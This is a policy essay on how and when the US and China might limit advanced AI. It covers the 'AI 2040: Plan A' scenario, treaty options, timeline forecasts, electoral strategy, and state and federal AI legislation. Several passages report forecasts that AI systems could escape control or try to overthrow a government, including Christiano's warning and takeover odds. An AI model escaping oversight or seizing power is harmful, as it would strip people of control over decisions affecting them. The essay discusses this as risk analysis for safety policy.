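*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, takes a different view of the timing. The research group is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about rapid AI progress. The new scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do. The group doesn't predict that they will do it, but considers the plan plausible enough to aim for.

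In the scenario, AI becomes a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Reporters and voters keep asking both candidates what they will do about it, and the candidates try out "increasingly dramatic ideas". The United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, after the election. They severely limit AI progress and robot production, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The dates leave very little time. The new president takes office on 20 January 2029, between 11 and 23 months before superintelligence would otherwise appear. Obama and Medvedev needed about a year just to negotiate New START, and they had decades of earlier treaties to build on. Negotiators would have to reach an AI agreement faster, on a subject where they have far less experience. The plan is more realistic if AI progresses more slowly than the group expects, or if officials have done much of the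 work before the inauguration.

Dave Friedman objects that an election mandate wouldn't give a president the administrative means to carry out the plan. A president could win in November 2028 by promising to stop the race to superintelligence and still take office in January with no inspectors, no reliable count of who owns which chips, and no legal power to enter a company's data centre.

A defender of the plan could answer that the government can build much of the apparatus before the election. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, and the Chip Security Act and the FRONTIER Act would add ways to track chips and check the largest developers' records. If the dialogue with China continues, some officials will have met their counterparts. This is reasonable, but it makes an agreement in 2029 depend on what Trump and the new Congress do in 2027 and 2028. If they build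 nothing, the next president would probably spend most of 2029 building the apparatus.

An unnamed commenter on the group's announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume American leaders will see AI safety and competition with China as one problem by 2028. The commenter thinks most politicians treat them as separate, and that a candidate who wanted the simplest and most dramatic answer would promise to take over the AI companies instead of negotiating with Beijing. The commenter also doubts that the United States could have a deal with China while leaving frontier AI in private hands.

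Trump and Bessent have already linked AI safety to China, although Trump uses the link mainly to argue against slowing down. The reader is probably right about the appeal of simple answers, since in the 2026 midterms voters cared about AI largely because of data centres and their costs. The claim about private companies is weaker, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, including American ones. A president could therefore regulate AI companies under a treaty without the government owning them, as long as Congress passed a law to let the inspectors in.

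### Which form could be finished in time

Negotiators can choose among several forms of agreement. The ones that bind companies most firmly also take the longest.

| Form | What it could contain | What it needs before 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binding limits on training, with inspections | A text signed by about mid-2028, then 67 senators if all vote |
| Agreement approved by ordinary law | The same | A finished text, majorities in both chambers and 60 senators to end debate |
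| Executive agreement | Warnings about incidents, exchange of testing methods | Agreement between the two governments |
| Parallel domestic rules | Similar reporting and testing duties, or a temporary pause | Action by each government at home |

The Senate took five and a half months to approve the INF Treaty after Reagan signed it, and eight and a half months to approve New START. Trump would have to sign an AI treaty by mid-April 2028 at the slower pace, or by mid-July at the faster one, for the Senate to approve it before its members change in January 2029. Winning enough votes may be easier than meeting that deadline, because many of the 56 Democrats want limits on AI and Republican senators would find it harder to oppose a treaty from Trump than one from a Democrat. Negotiators would have about a year and a half to write the whole text, and the two countries have not yet defined an incident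 in their dialogue.

Congress could take even longer to pass the law needed for inspections. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law for inspections until October 1998, as part of a large spending bill. A similar gap would push an AI treaty's inspections well into the next presidency.

Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law. If every Democrat supported it, the agreement would need the votes of four Republican senators instead of 11. Congress approved Trump's North American trade agreement in a similar way, under special rules that prevented a filibuster. Senators could filibuster an AI agreement unless Congress created similar rules for it.

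An executive agreement is much quicker, and it suits the subjects Trump and Xi have already discussed. The two governments could define which incidents they must report, name the officials who take the calls, and set a deadline for warning each other. They could also compare tests for dangerous abilities without revealing how a model works. The US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, so a law requiring American developers to report incidents would make the warning channel more useful.

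An executive agreement could not easily go further. It would carry no power over private companies, and a 1961 law forbids the executive branch from committing the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes a law. Whether that law covers a limit on military AI is debatable, but opponents could cite it in court or in Congress.

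Parallel rules would not require a joint text. Each government would adopt its own limits and pledge to keep them as long as the other does. The United States and the Soviet Union paused nuclear tests this way from late 1958 until September 1961, without a treaty. China can impose such rules on its companies quickly. Trump would usually need Congress, although the September accord gives him a voluntary version for six companies. But each side would have to judge for itself whether the other is complying, and a secret training run is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

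Of these forms, Trump and Xi have the best chance of completing an executive agreement on incidents and testing. They could sign it at the British G20 summit, or even in late 2028, because it needs no vote in Congress. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. Such institutions matter more as Trump's term runs out. Reagan left his successor a draft of START. A detailed text on incident warnings, tested by officials in both countries, would similarly give the president who takes office in 2029 more to work with than another statement that humans should stay in control.

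## Should advocates press the present leaders or wait for the next ones?

Trump has shown little interest in firm limits on superintelligence. Advocates of such limits can keep trying to change his mind or focus on the people who might replace him. The right choice depends partly on how soon AI could do something that no later agreement could undo. Forecasters' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years.

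### Forecasts beside the calendar

Forecasters often seem to disagree more than they do because they are predicting when different events will happen. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. An "automated coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

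In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected the automated coder around mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it around mid-2030. By November the group expected much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

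The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI itself had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that basis, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. The effect matters because it can compound,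 as better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts of short timelines rest on benchmarks that are tidier than real work. It cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, in which the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the earlier scenario *AI 2027* would predict.

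Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expects a much longer wait. The panel consisted of experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, according to Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI would have to outperform an expert in the top tenth in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*,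 which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI, making the prediction hard to score.

| Forecast | What it dates | When | Before or after January 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Before |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | After |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Before |
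| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | About even odds of arriving at least a year before |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Just under 50% in 2027 | Probably before |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AGI, on the definition above | 2050 | Long after |

Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the 2050 date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. But forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores over 18 months could still be right that the last few human skills will take decades to automate.

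In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the effect of the policies that advocates want. An 18-month pause agreed in mid-2027 could move the critical period into the next presidency.

A later agreement could still be useful even if a superhuman AI researcher already exists by then. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI gains some ability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He thinks humanity could realistically pass that point during 2027 but probably won't.

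### The case for working with the leaders now in office

Some advocates argue that short timelines leave no time to wait for new leaders. If the crucial decisions fall in the next two or three years, Trump, Xi and the heads of a few AI companies will make them, while the two countries trust each other very little. A strategy that needs a thoughtful president or a working system of international cooperation would then fail, however well designed. On this view, advocates should learn what the present leaders want and look for an arrangement that serves those interests.

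Advocates were already making this argument in April 2026, though the November forecasts support it much better than Kokotajlo's forecast did at the time. In April, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2029, which made it more likely to arrive after Trump's term than during it.

Paul Christiano has made the most prominent recent case for acting at once. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to lead safety work at the US government's centre for testing AI. Speaking only for himself in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that a group of AI systems beyond human control could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He thinks developers should probably slow down now and use the time to build the security and oversight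 they would need to stop later. Mother Jones points out that even among people who worry about such disasters, most expect them to be a few years away.

Working with present leaders also means accepting their motives. Trump has said repeatedly that he doesn't want to give up the American lead, and a proposal that ignores this will probably fail. Some advocates also suspect that Trump and Xi, at their age, would personally lose from a long pause, because advanced AI might produce medicines that extend their lives, but there is no good evidence that either man thinks this way.

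The midterms also removed some options. A plan to nationalise the leading AI companies might have been possible if Republicans had kept Congress and Trump had wanted it, but a Democratic Congress would be unlikely to give him that much power over the companies.

### The case for the 2028 primaries

Seth Herd, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues the opposite. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) recommends electing a next president, from either party, who sincerely worries about AI. Voters already distrust AI, and he expects them to distrust it more after job losses and further accidents. Both candidates will therefore sound cautious by the general election of November 2028, and voters won't be able to tell which of them means it. He thinks the useful choice is in the primaries, while the field is still open, so advocates should spend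 the time until the end of 2027 finding suitable candidates or persuading the likely ones.

Herd thinks a cautious speech has some value even when the speaker has no firm opinion. He suggests that people tend to come to believe what they keep saying, and that a candidate who needs a position on AI will hire advisers who care about it. He also compares the government's present inaction with January 2020, when few officials seemed ready to act on COVID. Public opinion changed within weeks.

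Herd believes a concerned president could easily slow AI development, even without Congress. "Easily" seems too strong, given the limits on what an executive order can require. A president could still put a lot of pressure on companies that want government contracts and export licences.

Herd's timing has also become more doubtful. In August he relied on *AI 2040* to place most of the danger in the presidential term that begins in 2029, but the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the autumn of 2027, voters in the first Democratic primary, on 22 January 2028, will be a few months too late to choose who responds to it.

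### Will AI be an issue in 2028?

Herd's plan works only if voters or party leaders care enough about AI to affect a nomination. A commenter on Herd's post cited a poll in which about a third of voters put the economy first, 7 percent named immigration, and AI did not appear among the top issues. Asked which party was better on AI, 51 percent either didn't care or saw no difference, compared with about 20 percent on immigration and crime. The commenter concluded that AI would not decide many primary votes.

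Herd accepted that few voters yet have AI in mind when they vote, but replied that voters' concerns are so fragmented that AI wouldn't need to become the top issue. If voters cared about it as much as immigration, he said, candidates would have to address it and employ people who understood it.

McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, although it was missing from Gallup's list of voters' concerns when he wrote. He expects the best models to be 250 times more capable by then, because researchers have found capabilities doubling about every four months. His arithmetic is correct, since eight doublings over 32 months give a 256-fold increase. But voters respond to lost jobs and higher bills, and a 250-fold rise on a test wouldn't increase either 250-fold. Naam's data from inside OpenAI are another reason to expect a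 smaller effect.

In May, Axios also expected anti-AI candidates in both parties, in *Everything converges in 2028*. But when the AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027*, the biggest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey the group had chosen as a measure showed no increase, although the group thought people were paying more attention to AI than a year earlier.

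The midterms have since settled part of the dispute, because the NBC exit poll means it is no longer plausible that voters are indifferent to AI. But NBC asked about data centres by name. A voter who called them crucial could still have answered "the economy" to an open question about the most important issue, so the result doesn't refute the commenter's poll. The election supports Herd only on what candidates will talk about. They now have good reason to attack data centres, which they can do without having a view on superintelligence. To learn whether a candidate is serious, an advocate would have to ask about something less popular or less familiar, such as whether the candidate would delay an American model that Chinese companies were close to matching.

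Elections can also distract people from AI. Mother Jones notes that METR published its report on 5 November, two days after the midterms, when the results dominated the news. During the 2028 campaign, even an important finding about AI could get little attention if it came out in the week of a debate.

### The danger of making AI safety partisan

A candidate who campaigns on AI safety gives opponents a reason to attack it. Both parties are about equally wary of AI at present, and Herd cites a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute in which partisan differences were negligible. He suggests directing more of the persuasion at conservatives to keep the balance. Primaries may also be less risky than the general election, since candidates mostly compete within their own party.

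This became harder in November 2026, because the backlash against data centres helped Democrats. If a Democrat wins the presidency after campaigning for AI limits, Republican senators may treat those limits as a Democratic programme. That would do little harm to an executive order, but a lot to a bill that faces a filibuster and even more to a treaty. Herd's strategy could therefore produce a president who wants strong AI policy and a Senate minority determined to block it.

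### Who might be president

In August a commenter on Herd's post reviewed the likely candidates, using odds from the prediction market Kalshi. The odds predate the midterms and have probably changed.

| Possible candidate | Chance of becoming president | Record on AI, according to the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, Republican | 22% | Has read *AI 2027* and expects AI to matter greatly, but wants fast development and tends to dismiss safety concerns |
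| Marco Rubio, Republican | 13% | Has said almost nothing about AI; strongly opposed to the Chinese government |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Democrat | 13% | Has proposed a halt to data centre construction and chip exports, but calls AI a bubble |
| Jon Ossoff, Democrat | 11% | Has pressed for mandatory DNA-synthesis screening, to make AI-assisted biological weapons harder to build |
| Gavin Newsom, Democrat | 9% | As governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one the next year |

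Advocates who wait for the next president are therefore depending on this field of candidates, and the person most likely to win, as of August, was sceptical of safety rules. To the commenter, Ossoff seemed to take catastrophic risks seriously, but his position on AI development in general was unclear. Ocasio-Cortez's bill would slow the industry more than any of the others' proposals, but for reasons that have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

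The commenter also thought it unrealistic to find a little-known champion and get them elected president within two years, since market odds for such outsiders were below 20 percent. Persuading the front-runners looks more promising, because they have time to learn about the subject and change their positions. Vance is worth persuading under either strategy, because he can speak to Trump now and might succeed him.

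### An example with invented numbers

A simple model shows how the disagreement about timing affects the choice. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose advocates have a 10 percent chance of getting a deal from the present leaders, and that this deal would be worth 60 on some scale of benefit. They have a 25 percent chance of getting a better deal, worth 100, from the next leaders. The later chance exists only if nothing irreversible happens first, and *h* is the probability that something does. The expected values are:

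- Press now only: 0.10 × 60 = 6
- Wait only: (1 − *h*) × 0.25 × 100 = 25(1 − *h*)
- Try both times: 6 + 0.90 × 25(1 − *h*)

The last formula assumes that advocates stop if the early attempt succeeds, so the later term counts only in the 90 percent of cases where the early attempt fails.

| *h* | Press now only | Wait only | Try both times | The early attempt does net harm if its failure cuts the later chance from 25% to below |
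|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 25 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 25% | 6 | 18.75 | 22.9 | 19% |
| 50% | 6 | 12.5 | 17.25 | 14% |
| 76% | 6 | 6 | 11.4 | No cut is large enough |
| 90% | 6 | 2.5 | 8.25 | No cut is large enough |

Only waiting is better than only pressing now whenever *h* is below 76 percent. Few forecasters seem that pessimistic about the period before January 2029. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if companies build AI as fast as they can, but he gives no date.

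But advocates can try both times, which gives the highest value in every row as long as a failed attempt does no damage. In that case, the early attempt helps if the early deal is worth more than the expected value of waiting, whatever its chance of success. At *h* = 50 percent, the early deal is worth 60 and waiting is worth 12.5, so trying early would help even if the chance of success were 1 percent instead of 10. Trump's reluctance is therefore not by itself a reason to stop asking him.

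A better reason to wait is that a failed campaign could reduce the chance of success later. The last column shows how large that reduction would have to be to justify waiting. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 would set *h* near zero. Campaigning now would then do more harm than good if failure lowered the later chance by just five points, from 25 to 20 percent. At *h* = 50 percent, the later chance would have to fall by almost 11 points. Advocates could cause this damage by tying the cause to one politician, or by announcing that 2027 is the last chance and then losing credibility when 2028 arrives without a disaster.

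Changing other inputs can reverse the result. If the early deal were worth only 10, securing it would be a slight loss at *h* = 50 percent, because it would replace the prospect of a later deal, worth 12.5. That assumes an early deal rules out a later one. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can strengthen a modest agreement, but the partial test ban may have delayed a full ban. If dividing limited staff and funds between two campaigns halved each one's chance of success, trying both times would be worth about 8.9, less than waiting alone.

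The model leaves out how its inputs affect each other. An accident that made AI look more dangerous would raise *h* and might also make Trump more willing to sign an agreement. An early agreement on incident warnings could lower *h* even if it had little other value, which would make the later attempt more valuable. The model also assigns no value to a future in which leaders agree on nothing and AI turns out safe anyway. And it treats the next president as an average, although the chances of an agreement might be very different under Vance than under Ossoff.

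### Work that is useful either way

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there will be time after 2027, and equally bad if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Some preparation avoids both problems. In the model, at *h* = 50 percent, raising just one of the chances by five points adds between 2 and 2.5 to the value of trying both times. Preparation that raised both by that much would add 4.5.

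A finished draft bill is the simplest example, since Congress could use it in late 2027, in January 2029, or whenever an accident created demand for it. McGuire warns that the longer lawmakers put off serious work, the more likely they are to write AI policy in a hurry after a crisis, and he expects such policy to protect the public badly and hurt the industry. Drafting now helps even if Congress doesn't use the bill for years, but somebody has to keep it up to date. A bill that covers models above a fixed amount of computing power could miss dangerous ones once developers learn to train them with less.

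Access to evidence may be even more useful, because it would help settle how much time there is. METR's researchers could make their findings only because Anthropic gave them access. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to Mother Jones, but it could withdraw that access. METR's Ajeya Cotra says the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. A law requiring developers to show independent evaluators their internal measurements would be equally useful to Trump and his successor. If those measurements showed that AI was not speeding up research much, advocates could reasonably put more of their effort into 2028.

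Verification methods would help in fewer situations. They would let an inspector confirm, without learning a company's secrets, that a data centre isn't carrying out a forbidden training run. They would be vital if the United States and China negotiated limits, whoever was president, but nearly useless if neither country wanted any. Researchers need years to develop and test these methods, and disputes over detection slowed the nuclear test ban talks, so even an advocate who expects serious talks only in 2029 would want that work to start now.

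Both strategies also need people who understand AI safety. Presidential candidates will hire policy advisers during 2027, and a new administration will have thousands of posts to fill in early 2029. Meanwhile, officials need to run the tests and incident warnings that Trump has already approved. Career civil servants are especially worth training because most of them, unlike the president's appointees, stay when the presidency changes hands.

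## When should advocates accept a compromise because time is short?

Even well-prepared advocates will often be offered a weaker measure than the one they drafted. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" and "only the first step" when he co-sponsored it in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, feared in its 2024 communications strategy that laws meant to keep humanity alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises".

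People disagree about how a weak measure affects the chance of a strong one. Suppose the weak measure is worth *w* and a later, stronger one would add *S*. The chance of getting the stronger one is *p* if advocates refuse the offer and *q* if they accept it. Accepting is better when *w* + *qS* > *pS*, or *w* > (*p* − *q*)*S*. If *w* is 10 and *S* is 100, advocates should accept unless doing so cuts the later chance by more than 10 percentage points.

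A weak law can lower the chance of a second law if legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, as may have happened after the partial test ban. It can also raise that chance by creating an agency that learns what the first law missed. Both effects matter less when time is short, because Congress may never get to a second law. Advocates who expect dangerous AI within two years should therefore care mostly about *w*, what the measure would do in those two years.

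### Compromises that nobody should make

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argues in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that some agreements are wrong whatever they achieve. He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. His examples include the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938 and the protection of slavery in the US Constitution. Other compromises may be unfair or foolish, but people can judge them by their harms and benefits.

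Margalit also contrasts an economic picture of politics, in which everything can be traded, with a religious one, in which some things are sacred and can't be. People who think superintelligence would kill everyone may see permission to build it as something nobody may trade. But a law that only requires incident reports gives companies no new permission, since they can already build whatever they like. Such a law may be a bad bargain, but it isn't a rotten compromise by Margalit's standard.

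### California's strong bill and its weaker successor

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August 2024 over the opposition of Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

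Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener used the group's report to shape a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
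| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

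SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to about $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train, ten times the limit in SB 53. SB 53 also dropped every provision that could have stopped a release.

Most of those who changed sides did so because the bill had changed. Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53. Meta had opposed SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European standards instead. By June 2026 it had published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines.

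Later laws give mixed evidence on whether SB 53 was a first step. In New York, California's compromise seems to have weakened a stronger bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final version drops the ban and limits those fines to $3 million, but it keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates a state office to oversee developers.

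Illinois followed in May 2026, when its lawmakers passed SB 315 to make developers of the largest models more open and accountable, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, proposed a similar bill, but the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "an unfixable bill", and it did not pass the senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

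In Congress, SB 53 looks more like a first step. The FRONTIER Act has the same computing threshold as the California law and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it adds the outside audits that California left out.

### What Washington offered for displacing state laws

SB 53 gave advocates less than they wanted, but it took away nothing they already had. Federal preemption would override existing state laws, so advocates have to ask what Congress would replace those laws with.

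The first compromise, offered in 2025, gave advocates almost nothing. The moratorium in the budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Its supporters later shortened it to five and applied it only to states seeking federal broadband grants (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, accepted a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, then withdrew her support a day later. She helped lead the effort to remove the moratorium, which succeeded by 99 votes to 1. Because opponents refused the compromise, states kept all their AI laws. The deadline helped opponents, because Republican leaders wanted to finish the budget bill by 4 July and had no time for a long dispute over one provision.

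In November 2025, Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules into the defence bill "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called the idea "a poison pill", and the attempt failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which wants Congress to preempt state laws, concedes that lawsuits "can only tackle one law at a time". Supporters of preemption therefore still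 needed Congress to pass a law, and they had to offer more to get one.

The White House framework of March 2026 offered protections for children and for people whose voice or likeness AI companies copy. It opposed any new federal body to regulate AI, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, and had no national policy on the risks of frontier models (Transformer, *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*). In June the White House proposed a more specific trade, in which Congress would displace state AI laws and pass bills on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Parents might want these bills, but they would do very little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

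That same month, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered actual safety rules in their discussion draft. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit requirement and the draft's block on state laws about AI development would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

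In July the sponsors narrowed the compromise. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

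### Who would accept the trade

Several advocates who rejected the June draft later supported the July bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it displaced so much state law. He called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting some flaws. The consumer group Public Knowledge also opposed the draft and then endorsed the bill, according to *ICYMI*, a release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, said the new version was "very much a step in the right direction" but that important issues remained.

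Calvin's and Bullock's comments on the bill come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. Even in this collection, some supporters set conditions. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, was harder to satisfy. Its president, Brad Carson, called the June preemption clause a "generational mistake" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July he welcomed the changes but said that "key concerns remain" (ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*). ARI would accept narrow preemption only in exchange for a strong federal system. It argues in *The Path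 for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must do the independent checking at first because a reliable market of private auditors doesn't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private organisations from the start, so narrowing the preemption further would not settle ARI's dispute with the sponsors.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He opposed the June draft's preemption, but his group still wants a federal law. The group's policy manager argued in Fortune (2026) that developers lack clear legal obligations and federal agencies lack formal direction.

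Anton Leicht, who studies AI politics at the Carnegie Endowment, made a broader case for a bargain in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He argued that safety advocates and supporters of rapid AI development both understand how powerful the technology could become, and that both could lose influence within their political coalitions. If they made a deal, they could write the policy together before people with less interest in advanced AI took over. He also pointed to the $200 million that pro-industry political groups had ready to spend against safety advocates. That threat looks weaker now that many industry-backed candidates have lost.

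*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. The White House was less enthusiastic, and *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) described it as sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

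### How the midterms changed the bargain

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined AI package in December. Republicans then controlled both chambers but needed seven Democratic senators to end debate, so Democrats could block a preemption bill but couldn't pass a safety bill of their own.

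From January, Democrats will write the bills, though they will still need votes from a few Republican senators. Trahan's revised outline reflects this change. It would let stricter state laws survive, which she calls "floor preemption" (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

Democrats also have less to lose if the talks fail. They took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships, according to Lau and colleagues, so they can pass more state laws while Congress is deadlocked. In Washington they will control spending bills and could try to defund the task force that sues states.

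Companies are in a worse position than before the election. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said on 1 December that companies wanted one harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Floor preemption wouldn't guarantee a single approach, because any state could add stricter rules. Companies would take on federal audits and get little in return. Trahan may have improved the bill for safety advocates while removing the main reason for Republican senators and Trump to accept it.

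Some compromise is still possible. At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections in a federal law. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would get something close to a single standard. Fiefia rejected a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Congress could also preempt only state duties that repeat federal ones, starting when the federal rules take effect, as AVERI wants. This would give companies less than they asked for but more than they would get from a federal floor.

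### Groups that want a halt

PauseAI, a grassroots campaign, wants governments to pause training of the most powerful general AI systems "until we know how to build them safely". MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide and believes "nothing less than this" will prevent disaster. ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers in the United States and Britain, says policies that don't directly target superintelligence "will predictably fail at addressing these risks". Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a domestic ban on data centres and asks for a global prohibition that takes effect only if other countries join.

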